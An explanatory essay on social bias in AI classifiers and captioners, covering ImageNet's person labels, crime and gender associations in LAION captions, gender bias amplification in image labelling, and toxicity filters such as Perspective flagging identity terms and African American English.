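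Asking strangers to match photos to nouns works for "Burmese cat", but for "loser" it means asking them which people look like losers. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen found a photo of a child in sunglasses labeled "failure, loser, non-starter" and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labeled "snob". Other categories for people included "drug addict", "kleptomaniac" and "bad person", along with racist and misogynistic slurs.

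Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen brought this to public attention in September 2019 with the website ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photo, the site looked for a face, and a classifier returned the closest of ImageNet's categories for people. Some visitors got "woman" or "microeconomist" and others got racist labels. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* reported that the site was used more than a million times a day and had classified an Axios journalist as a "flibbertigibbet".

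Some AI experts complained that the site gave a false impression of ImageNet, which people mostly use to recognise objects. They had a point, because Crawford and Paglen had deliberately trained their classifier only on the categories for people. A model trained on the subset of 1,000 categories used in most research could not have labelled anyone a "loser", because only three of those categories were for people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

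ImageNet did contain insulting categories for people, and its own team agreed that most of its categories for people should be removed. For *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) had 12 graduate students review all 2,832 of them. The students judged 1,593 unsafe, either because the word was offensive or because it could offend if misapplied, as with religion or sexual orientation. Those categories contained 600,040 images, more than half of ImageNet's pictures of people. The team thought that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories described something visible. Nobody can tell from a photo whether a man is a philanthropist, so a classifier trained on that category learns what the labellers think philanthropists look like.

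### What models learn from captions

Deleting categories does not help with a model like CLIP, which learns its words from captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined such captions. They used software to find about 200 million people in the LAION-400M images and label each person's apparent gender and race. They then took the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset.

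People who appeared Middle Eastern made up about three times the expected share. The share was 51% higher than expected for people who appeared Black and 57% higher for men, but 22% lower for people who appeared white. The racial labels are approximate, although in a check on 648 images the software agreed with human judges almost as well as the judges agreed with each other. A caption with a crime word also doesn't necessarily describe the person in the picture as a criminal, since that person may be a victim, a police officer or an actor. CLIP's training doesn't separate these cases, because it matches the whole caption to the whole image.

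The effect of such captions on a finished model is clearer for gender than for race. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often each of thousands of words for social roles and traits appeared with pictures of women and with pictures of men. A linear fit to those figures predicted 60–70% of the variation in how strongly the models linked each word to one gender. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared in captions of people who weren't white. Captions are therefore the obvious possible explanation for the link between dark skin and "criminal", but nobody has yet shown how much of it they cause.

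In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to search a set of images for "terrorist", and it returned mostly pictures of Middle Eastern men. They found the same stereotype in a dataset used to train such models.

Collecting more varied photos may not be enough to break such links. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) studied the successor to LAION-400M, using automatic tools to analyse 79,902 faces in 464,161 images recovered from a sample of about a million web addresses. By its estimates, 50–60% of the faces were white and 57–70% were male, and men were strongly over-represented among the angry faces. The part with non-English captions was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part, and even more male.

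Dominguez-Catena and colleagues caution that such imbalances don't translate directly into a model's errors, and they did not count words such as "criminal". Doubling the number of photos of Middle Eastern people in a dataset by adding more from the same war reporting would balance the faces better, but the captions would be just as negative.

### Captions for photographs of "human zoos"

Some image models write their own descriptions without a list of labels. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, Midjourney, a commercial image generator that can also describe pictures. In July 2024 they submitted 134 photographs of "human zoos", the "ethnographic exhibitions" mentioned earlier. Midjourney's moderation filter rejected 34. The researchers generated 20 captions for each of the other 100 and sorted the 2,000 captions by type of harm.

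The researchers counted 221 captions, or 11%, as dehumanising. Midjourney described Senegalese people in a pond in Liège as "dogs standing on hind legs inside the pool". Captions for other pictures included "African savages" and "African American chimpanzee". The researchers also counted another 535 instances that treated adults as childlike and 1,090 that erased something about the people's culture or situation. A photograph from Brussels in 1958 shows a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl behind a fence, and one caption presented it as a scene of inclusivity.

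The count of animal comparisons is more convincing than some of the other counts. Alenichev and colleagues coded words such as "African" and "traditional" as harmful because they reduce distinct peoples to a type, but such words can also be fair descriptions, and the team concedes that the coding was subjective. They tested only Midjourney, on a convenience sample of pictures that were already common online, so its makers may have trained it on those photographs and their old captions. Europeans had also staged the scenes to make people look primitive, so a family snapshot would be less likely to prompt harmful descriptions.

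A newer model did much better on ordinary pictures. Girrbach and colleagues used InternVL3-8B, released in 2025, to describe the people they had found in LAION-400M. Its descriptions rarely contained crime-related words and were positive in tone overall, even though the original captions of many of the same images linked Black and Middle Eastern people to crime. The team had asked the model to describe the person, a request unlikely to prompt mentions of crime, but many products would use a model the same way.

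Crime-related language has become rare in at least one recent captioning model, and animal labels have become rare in tests on clear portraits. There is less evidence of improvement on harder pictures, where the Meta and "human zoo" studies still found many animal comparisons. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Do the audits create the errors they find?

The percentages depend on both the model and the list of labels, so they don't measure how often a real product would give someone an insulting label. OpenAI, Birhane and Hazirbas put insulting words on their lists, made a model choose a label and counted how often it chose an insulting one. A product doesn't have to offer "criminal" as a label. Adding "child" to the list removed most of the errors for young children. The choice of labels can also create or hide differences between groups, as it may have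 done for white faces in OpenAI's audit.

The objection is weaker as a defence of the products, because it depends on whoever writes the list being careful. Radford and colleagues mention that a user could use CLIP to pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store. Before CLIP, a company that wanted to do this had to collect and label examples of shoplifters, and could hold some back to measure the classifier's errors. With CLIP, it can type the word and start the same day without a test set.

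In photo search, each user chooses the words that the model matches to images. Someone who searches for "terrorist" will get the nearest matches even if the collection contains no terrorists, unless the developers set a minimum similarity or block the word. This is also a forced choice, but it results from the product's design. In the "human zoo" study, the prompts given to Midjourney did not include the word "savage".

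Developers who control the list of labels can reduce the risk by ignoring labels with low scores. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 300 occupations to choose from for photographs of members of Congress. When they accepted any label that scored above 0.5%, "prisoner" and "mobster" appeared for men. At a threshold of 4%, the highest-scoring labels were words such as "lawmaker", because the list included a label that fitted the photographs.

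A threshold of 4% could not have protected the children in the FairFace test, because every photo would still have received a label. Softmax scores add up to 100%, so with 21 labels the highest must be at least about 4.8%, however badly they all fit. The developers would have needed a much higher threshold, a minimum for the similarity score itself, or someone to notice before release that the list had no label for children.

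## Gender stereotypes in image labelling

Wrongly labelling someone a "criminal" is always an insult, but a model can also repeat a stereotype using only ordinary words such as "woman" and "cooking". Nobody would notice this from a single photo. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on photos in which 33% of the people cooking were men. In new photos, only 16% of the people the model labelled as cooking were men.

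*Bias amplification* occurs when a model's outputs link a group to a label more strongly than its training data did. Women outnumbered men by two to one in one model's training photos of cooking, and by more than five to one in the labels it produced.

### Measuring the cooking effect

The cooking photos came from imSitu, a collection of web images. Each image has a table that names the activity and who or what fills each role in it, such as a woman cooking with a spatula. The model predicted the activity and the roles together, so it could use "cooking" as a clue both to a spatula that was hard to see and to the cook's gender.

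Zhao and colleagues kept 212 activities that people do. They also trained a model on COCO, a standard collection of photos labelled with everyday objects, using 66 objects that often appear with people. COCO doesn't record gender, so they took it from human-written captions and dropped any photo whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman.

"Men Also Like Shopping" calculates an activity's bias score by dividing the number of photos showing one gender by the number showing either. In the training photos, cooking scores 0.67 for women and 0.33 for men. An activity leans towards whichever gender scores above 0.5. The amplification is that gender's score in the model's output minus its score in the training data, which for cooking is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The paper then averages the amplification over all the activities.

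On average, the gender skew in the training data grew by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects in the models' output. Where one gender made up more than 70% of the people in the training data for an activity or object, the average increase was larger, at 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects. Men made up 40% of the people serving in the training photos but 12% in the model's output. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% to 100%.

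Cooking is therefore an unusually strong example, with a shift more than three times the average. The model amplified the bias of only 46% of the activities, but 66% of the objects.

### Why the more accurate guess exaggerates

The model exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training data without being trained to do so. Suppose it labels 100 cooking photos, 67 of which show women. In half of the photos the cook's gender is clear, and the model labels it correctly. In the other half the cook has turned away or is out of focus, and the model's only evidence is that most cooks in its training photos were women.

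The model could label every unclear photo "woman", or it could label a random 67% of them "woman" and the rest "man". The results below are averages and assume that women are equally common in both halves.

| Rule for the 50 unclear photos | Photos labelled "woman" | Men labelled "woman" | Women labelled "man" | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "woman" | 83.5 | 16.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
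| Guess in proportion to the data | 67 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 22.1 |

Always guessing "woman" is right for 67% of the unclear photos. Guessing "woman" for a random 67% of them is right for only about 56%, because the guess and the truth are both "woman" about 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67) and both "man" about 11% of the time (0.33 × 0.33). A developer who wants the fewest errors will choose to always guess "woman", and about 84 photos will be labelled as women.

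The first rule also mislabels half of the men and none of the women. The second rule makes more errors but divides them equally between the two groups.

The 84 in this example matches what Zhao and colleagues found, but they didn't report how many of their photos were unclear, so the match doesn't prove that the same thing happened in their study. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence from a different field. It examines a commercial database that American political campaigns use to guess voters' race from details such as name and address. The database holds a probability for every racial group for each voter, and labels the voter with the most likely one.

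In North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register, the share of voters labelled as African American was 28.2% too low. Dong and colleagues attributed 16.3 points of the shortfall to inaccurate probabilities and the other 11.9 to always picking the most likely label. They proved that the second problem remains even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, unless the model can identify everyone with certainty. Picking the most likely label usually undercounts minorities because their group is seldom the most likely one. The same rule overcounts Asian people in Hawaii and African Americans in Washington, DC, where they are the largest group.

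A model can also exaggerate a bias in its training data because of how it learns. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created an artificial bias to test this. They gave each image one of two labels and turned some images into photographic negatives, more often for one label than the other. A negative was therefore an easy but unreliable clue to the label, as a kitchen is to a cook's gender.

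The models amplified the link most strongly early in training, when they relied on the easy clue, and less as they learned to recognise what was in the picture. When Hall and colleagues made the label easy to see and the clue hard, the models instead weakened the link early in training. Models with very little capacity amplified the link the most, probably because they could learn little beyond the easy clue, but very large models amplified it more than mid-sized ones. The training setting that gave the best accuracy was not the one that gave the least amplification. These were small models and artificial groups, so the exact pattern may not hold for photos of people.

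### Correcting the labels afterwards

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the model's output without retraining the model. Their method, Reducing Bias Amplification, requires the share of men for each activity to stay within five percentage points of the share in the training data. For cooking, this means between 28% and 38% of the cooks should be men.

No single photo can satisfy or break such a rule, so the method works on a large batch. The software labels every photo as usual and checks the shares. If it has labelled too many cooks as women, it slightly lowers the score for "woman cooking" for every photo and labels the batch again. The photos where "man" was a close second change first. The software repeats this until the labels meet every rule or it has done 100 rounds.

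On the test photos, the average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 24.14% to 24.01% for activities and from 45.40% to 45.38% for objects. Those scores cover much more than gender, so the model's accuracy on gender alone could have fallen further.

For cooking, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, still below the 33% in the training data. After the correction, 102 of the 212 activities still broke the rule, down from 149.

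In the example of the 100 cooking photos, forcing the right total would reduce accuracy, because the model has no information about which of the unclear cooks are men. A real model usually has some. Dong and colleagues matched the overall share of each race with a negligible loss of accuracy by carefully choosing which voters to relabel.

### Does the activity change the gender, or the gender the activity?

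In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for COCO and found several problems with the measure.

One flaw in the 2017 measure is that it ignores how many men and women are in the photos overall. Men appear in about 71% of all COCO photos but only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. The 2017 measure treats ovens as leaning towards men because 56% is more than half. When the model strengthened the association with women by cutting men's share of oven photos by 10 percentage points, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

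The measure also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A model might wrongly report an oven in a photo of a woman, or wrongly report a woman in a photo of an oven. Zhao and colleagues had found that the link between men and keyboards grew from 0.70 to 0.83. The fault was in the gender labels. Men appeared in 70% of the photos that really had a keyboard, but the model labelled 78% of those photos as showing men. It reported keyboards *less* often than it should have in photos of men, in 0.20% of them instead of 0.32%.

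Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure keeps the two apart. For ovens and women, it calculates

- *from group to label*: how often the model reports an oven in photos of women, minus how often photos of women really contain one;
- *from label to group*: how often the model reports a woman in photos with ovens, minus how often photos with ovens really show one.

The measure treats a group and an object as positively linked if they appear together more often than they would by chance, given how common each is. For pairs that appear together less often than chance, it reverses the sign, so a positive result always means a stronger link than in the data. It then averages over all pairs. In the cooking example, the amplification from label to group is 0.835 − 0.67, or about 0.17. From group to label it is zero, because the model always identifies the activity correctly. *DPA* (2024) proposes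 a newer measure with the same two directions.

Wang and Russakovsky then masked the people in the photos and retrained the model. Amplification from label to group rose from 0.027 with the people visible to 0.049 with them completely masked. This fits the cooking example, since a model that can't see the person has to guess their group from the scene. Amplification from group to label fell slightly, because the model had less information about who was there.

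The two directions need different remedies, and fixing one can worsen the other. Equalizer, a captioning model built to get people's gender right, corrected "man" to "woman" in a caption for a photo of someone at a market stall. But it also replaced the bananas in the original caption with a red dress and an umbrella, neither of which was in the picture. A simpler solution for many products is to write "person" instead of guessing gender. This removes all the amplification from label to group, though developers still need to know the gender of people in some test photos to check for amplification from group to label.

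Wang and Russakovsky's most damaging finding for the 2017 result was that adjusting one threshold removed almost all of the average amplification. The COCO model labelled 75.6% of the photos as showing men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the threshold for "man" until the totals matched, the average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' method had only reduced it to 0.021.

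This suggests that much of the average effect in COCO came from a general bias towards "man", which the developers could have found by comparing two totals. The model may still have been biased for some objects, because a link that is too strong can cancel one that is too weak in the average, and the measure still had the oven problem.

### What should the model match?

*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that reducing amplification only brings a model's bias back to the level in its training data. If women appear in 67% of a collection's cooking photos because of what photographers like to sell, a model with a perfect amplification score still reproduces that proportion.

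The choice of comparison can determine whether a model is found to amplify bias. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations. Its answers had an amplification score of 0.137 compared with an equal split, but −0.125 compared with American employment statistics, which would mean that the model had weakened the link between gender and jobs. They also found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, although its false positive rates differed widely between two racial groups.

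Two models of the same design can reach the same accuracy but differ noticeably in bias amplification, only because their training started from different random numbers. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend training several models and reporting the range of scores. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 gave no error bars.

Recent models show another weakness of these scores. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open models that answer questions about pictures. They used an image generator to make pictures of workers in 15 occupations with their faces hidden, and a person checked each picture for signs of gender. When asked what the worker was doing, three models almost always wrote "the person". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes specified a gender, usually male.

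When the researchers prompted the models to guess "male" or "female", all four mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women usually do. Women hold 92% of hairdressing jobs in the United States, but the models labelled 88–97% of the hairdressers and 72–97% of the babysitters male. One model, prompted to explain its guess about a florist, wrote that people typically associate flower shops with women and then answered "male". Makeup artist was the only job that all four models labelled female.

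This differs from the cooking effect, because a model that exaggerated the usual gender of each job would have called nearly every hairdresser a woman. The models may instead be defaulting to the most common gender across all their training images, though Marin-Llobet and colleagues didn't test that. They did find that the models' internal processing of the pictures often favoured "female" for an occupation even when the models answered "male".

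If a model called nearly every hairdresser a man, a comparison with employment statistics would count this as strongly *negative* amplification. A developer who looked only at that score could mistake the absence of women from the answers for progress. The test also has limits, since the models were small and the question forced them to choose. If the generated figures tended to have a masculine build, some of the answers were also reasonable guesses.

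### Which links do people see as stereotypes?

Both measures of amplification are based on the assumption that strengthening a link is bad, whatever the object. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption against what people think in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*. The paper is the final version of the study with mock search results mentioned earlier. Its lead author, Angelina Wang, also wrote the 2021 critique with Russakovsky.

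The survey asked about 80 objects from COCO. About 20 people, half of them women, judged each object. Most of them saw a stereotype in only 13 of the objects. Nobody saw one in 18 others, including the keyboard, which was one of the main examples of a worrying link in the 2017 paper.

Wang and colleagues then took the 13 objects that each measure of amplification ranked as most biased. The 2017 measure's list included seven of the 13 stereotyped objects, and the directional measure's list included six. A random list would have included about two. The measures did much worse on Open Images, a larger collection with 600 kinds of object, 249 of which people saw as stereotyped. They picked out 124 and 120 of these, compared with about 103 expected by chance.

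The directional measure assigned all 13 of COCO's stereotyped objects to the gender people associated them with. The 2017 measure got 10 right and counted the other three, ovens, wine glasses and potted plants, as leaning towards men, although people associated them with women. A developer who used the 2017 measure to correct a photo labeller would shift "oven" from men towards women, producing more of the errors that repeat the stereotype.

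In 45% of their explanations, participants described what they thought people do, such as women carrying handbags, and in 22% they mentioned an occupation or role, such as women cooking while men go out to work. The same pairing could have several sources. People linked cats with women because of the phrase "cat lady", because men call women "kitten" and because they thought women preferred cats to dogs. When participants explained why a stereotype was harmful, they most often said that it excluded people (40%) or dictated what they should do (26%). One researcher sorted these answers, so the percentages are approximate.

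### Showing people the errors

The experiments used three kinds of false positive. A *stereotype-reinforcing* error matches a gender stereotype, such as when a search for "oven" returns a photo of a woman with no oven in it. A *stereotype-violating* error goes against the stereotype, such as when the same search returns a photo of a man with no oven. A *stereotype-neutral* error involves an object with no gender stereotype, such as a bowl.

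To see whether these errors change how people think or act, Wang and colleagues recruited 600 people and randomly gave each of them one kind. The participants imagined that they were searching their own phone for a picture they had taken. They saw a page of results for an object such as an oven or a hair dryer, with mistakes that a real model had made. The researchers then took 11 measurements in three areas:

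- *Beliefs*: who uses ovens more, who is more often the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are.
- *Attitudes*: feelings towards women, including respect, pity, disgust and envy, and agreement with statements expressing "benevolent" sexism, which treats women as needing protection.
- *Behaviour*: which tags participants gave to a picture of a person with an oven and a bowl, and how they captioned a picture of a man and a woman with one of those objects.

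The last task was well chosen because online workers like the participants label much of the data that developers use to train image models. If the errors had affected their tags, one model's mistakes could have entered another's training data. But after correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant differences, and participants held stereotyped beliefs whichever page they saw.

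The errors did bother people. In another experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In a larger experiment, 300 people used the same scale to rate how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 60 Open Images objects. The table shows how much higher people rated the stereotype-reinforcing errors than the other kind, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means they rated the other kind as worse.

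| Reinforcing errors compared with | All participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors (100 people) | 0.62 (0.32 to 0.91) | 1.06 (0.64 to 1.47) | 0.18 (−0.23 to 0.59) |
| Violating errors (100 people) | 0.28 (−0.01 to 0.58) | 0.73 (0.31 to 1.14) | −0.16 (−0.58 to 0.26) |
| Neutral errors (300 people) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.79) | 0.33 (0.21 to 0.45) |
| Violating errors (300 people) | −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.05) | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.38) | −0.34 (−0.46 to −0.22) |

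In both experiments, women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype as worse than errors that violated one or were neutral. The differences were about one point or less on a ten-point scale. In the larger experiment, men also rated reinforcing errors as somewhat worse than neutral ones, but they rated violating errors as worse still. The average difference between reinforcing and violating errors across all participants is close to zero only because women and men rated them in opposite orders.

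Much of the disagreement was about things people wear. Wang and colleagues separated the 13 wearable objects, such as lipstick, necklaces and football helmets, from the other 27 stereotyped objects. For the non-wearable objects, women rated reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse than violating ones, while men rated the two almost equally. Compared with these ratings, those for wearable objects shifted towards violating errors being worse, by 0.94 points among men and 0.69 among women.

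By the sum of these figures, men rated a violating error with a wearable object, such as detecting lipstick on a man, almost one point worse than a reinforcing one. Women also rated it worse, by about 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is less secure than the main results.

Each participant rated all three kinds of error, so many could probably guess what the researchers were looking for, which may have affected their ratings. In the smaller experiment, participants gave similar answers about harm to themselves and harm to society, so some may have rated how much they disapproved of an error rather than how much it hurt them.

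### How much can one page of search results show?

The 600-person experiment makes it unlikely that one page of bad search results has a large immediate effect on what people believe about women, but it had too few participants to detect small effects reliably. A comparison between two groups of 200 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance once researchers correct for testing many measures. An effect a third of that size would usually be missed, but it could still matter if a billion people used the product.

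Earlier experiments with image search found small effects. Wang and colleagues cite one in which the gender balance of the search results accounted for about 7% of people's later opinion of how many women worked in an occupation. In another, raising the share of women in the results from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%, raised people's estimates by roughly 5%. Those participants were estimating a quantity that the search results appeared to show them, and changing someone's view of whether women are competent is surely harder.

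Participants had also seen women in kitchens all their lives, in advertisements, films and their own homes. An experiment can't remove that exposure, and one more page of such pictures could hardly add much to it. Wang and colleagues therefore call their experiment a conservative test, and think long-term studies of real users would be more likely to find an effect. They also worry that readers will use the result to argue that such errors are harmless.

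It is reasonable to worry that a single page is too brief a test to show that stereotyped errors are harmless, but such a test also provides no evidence that the effects build up over the years. The claim that photo labellers make people more sexist is plausible but so far unproven, while there is direct evidence that many women dislike the errors.

### When reported harm may reflect prejudice

Wang and colleagues say that developers should give less weight to men's reports about lipstick, although these would seem to count as evidence of harm if women's reports do. They suggest that the men's reports may stem from a perceived threat to masculinity or from hostility to transgender people, which would make any mismatch between a person's apparent gender and their clothing unpleasant to see. In either case, a developer who worked to prevent the errors that upset men most would be helping to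 enforce the rule that men mustn't wear make-up.

The weak point is that the experiments didn't measure either attitude. A man might dislike the label because he despises men who wear lipstick, or because other boys tormented him at school for seeming feminine, and his rating would be the same. Wang and colleagues criticise other researchers for deciding by intuition which links are stereotypes, but they also make a moral judgement, openly, about whose distress is legitimate, which a survey can't settle.

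The advice to ask who objects to an error, and why, is hard to apply to a photo labeller. Raising the threshold for "oven" would reduce false "oven" labels in photos of men and women alike, so Wang and colleagues think such general fixes are not enough. But to treat "oven" differently for women, the software would have to identify which people in the photos are women, and Wang and Russakovsky had advised developers to avoid guessing gender wherever they can.

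## Text filters that misread dialect, identity words and second-language English

A text filter usually has only the words, with no information about the writer or the audience. Two common kinds of filter can therefore mistake an ordinary way of writing for wrongdoing. Toxicity filters search online comments for abuse, and AI-text detectors search essays and articles for machine-generated text.

The best-known toxicity filter is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and it returns a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the comment resembles ones that people found rude or unreasonable enough to drive others out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

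### How "gay" became a warning sign

Within months of the launch, people noticed high scores on harmless sentences. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low, according to Fortune (2017). *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides by Lucy Vasserman, who worked on the system, gives more examples from a model that Jigsaw had trained without any correction. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82. A sentence explaining that transgender people can have any sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a one-line definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

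Jigsaw's own researchers, Dixon, Li and colleagues, explained the cause in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They studied a model trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

These two figures can be used to estimate how strongly the word predicted toxicity. About 9.6% of the comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training comments, then about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). The last column below gives the same estimate for some other words.

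| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated chance that a comment containing it is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A model trained to match the raters' labels will therefore raise the score of any comment containing "gay". In a long comment, the other words can outweigh it, but "I am a gay man" has only four other words, and none of them is much evidence either way. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a short sentence with "gay" in it resembled abuse in two respects. The model had very few examples of rarer words, and only about 25 of the training comments contained "transgender".

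Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, recounts that the model did well on its test data and that the team then audited the raters' labels as an extra precaution, but users still found the problem. The comments had been labelled correctly, but the training data lacked thousands of ordinary sentences in which people mention that they are gay, and an audit of labels can't catch that. Google also says that most of the training comments with identity words for race, religion and gender were toxic. By the estimates above, that was true of "gay" but not of "black" or "muslim". A word can still raise a comment's toxicity score without appearing mostly in abuse, as long as it is more common in abusive comments than in others.

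### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding harmless examples that the training data lacked. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, assuming that an encyclopedia is rarely abusive. They checked 1,000 and found that 99.5% were harmless. For each of the worst-affected words, they added enough passages to bring its toxic share down to the average, and did so separately for short and long comments. On the figures above, "gay" alone would have needed about 3,200 passages. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages to test whether any extra text would have helped.

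They then tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences made by putting identity words into templates. Half were harmless, such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all [word]". For each word, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the gaps. The targeted passages reduced the total by 29%, while the random ones increased it by 5%.

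The repair barely changed the model's performance on ordinary comments. AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.960 for the original model and 0.959 for the repaired one, so a developer who looked only at this test would have slightly preferred the biased model.

Vasserman reports that the remedy brought a clear improvement on artificial sentences but "mixed results" on real comments. This isn't very surprising, because people argue and joke about identity in comment sections in ways that they don't in an encyclopedia. In short comments, where the bias had been worst, the remedy reduced it but didn't remove it. Jigsaw later released about two million real comments, and more than 3,000 teams entered its public competition to reduce the bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon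 and colleagues, 2019) used real comments marked with the identities they mention to look for subtler biases.

In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%.

How much such a gap matters depends on how a website uses the score. Researchers often treat anything above 0.7 as toxic. A site that deleted everything above that score would remove the film festival comment but keep the Black woman's remark. Dixon and colleagues point out that the gap could even help harmless comments containing "gay". If moderators read every comment before publishing it and start with the highest scores, these comments will appear sooner than others.

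### African American English

A filter can also penalise people who never mention their identity. African American English is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave Perspective pairs of phrases with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as equally harmless, scored 95%.

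Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets widely used to train hate-speech filters. Online workers had labelled the tweets, and a program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. Tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives.

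| Training data | False positive label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English than on white-aligned English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. It could still get 46.3% of the African American English tweets without the "offensive" label wrong because the collection had so few of them. If its errors on those tweets came to no more than 5.7% of all the tweets in the dialect, they can't have been more than about 12% of the total. A classifier could therefore score well on that test by calling nearly everything in the dialect offensive. The collection's compilers had searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, which probably brought in many tweets that used such words in a friendly way.

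On a broader collection of 56 million tweets, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label African American English "offensive" or "abusive". On tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race, the classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label a Black user's tweet "offensive" as a white user's. This gap is smaller, as one would expect if many Black users tweet in standard English, but measuring it doesn't require a program to guess the dialect.

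Sap and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons assume tweets in one dialect aren't really more offensive on average than tweets in another. So they ran an experiment to see whether raters' judgements depended on what they knew about the author. Three separate groups of online workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet from each group. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a hint about the author's race. The third was told to think about the author's likely race directly.

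| Answered "yes" for tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Told about dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The researchers tested average ratings that also counted the "maybe" answers. Both kinds of information significantly lowered the average for "offensive to anyone", but only thinking about race did so for "offensive to me".

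The experiment shows that raters judge tweets differently when they know more, which is a problem for a filter trained on ratings made without that knowledge. It doesn't show that the lower ratings are correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Asking speakers of the dialect to rate the same tweets would have been a better check.

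If the errors come from the labels, they are harder to fix than the errors with "gay", because adding more tweets would add more labels with the same errors. The false positive rates in the first table may also be too low, because they cover only tweets that raters had labelled inoffensive. When a rater and the classifier both wrongly called a friendly greeting offensive, the test counted the classifier as correct.

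Fortune (2019) reported that Jigsaw responded to these findings by saying that "context really matters" and that it was paying attention to this when preparing its data. Jigsaw also pointed to its model cards, which describe how a model should be used and how well it performs. Websites may learn about a bias from a model card, but the card doesn't change the scores the model gives.

### Insults between friends

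Drag queens often insult each other affectionately. Linguists call this "mock impoliteness", and some think it helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility from outsiders. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, which scored a significant number of the queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

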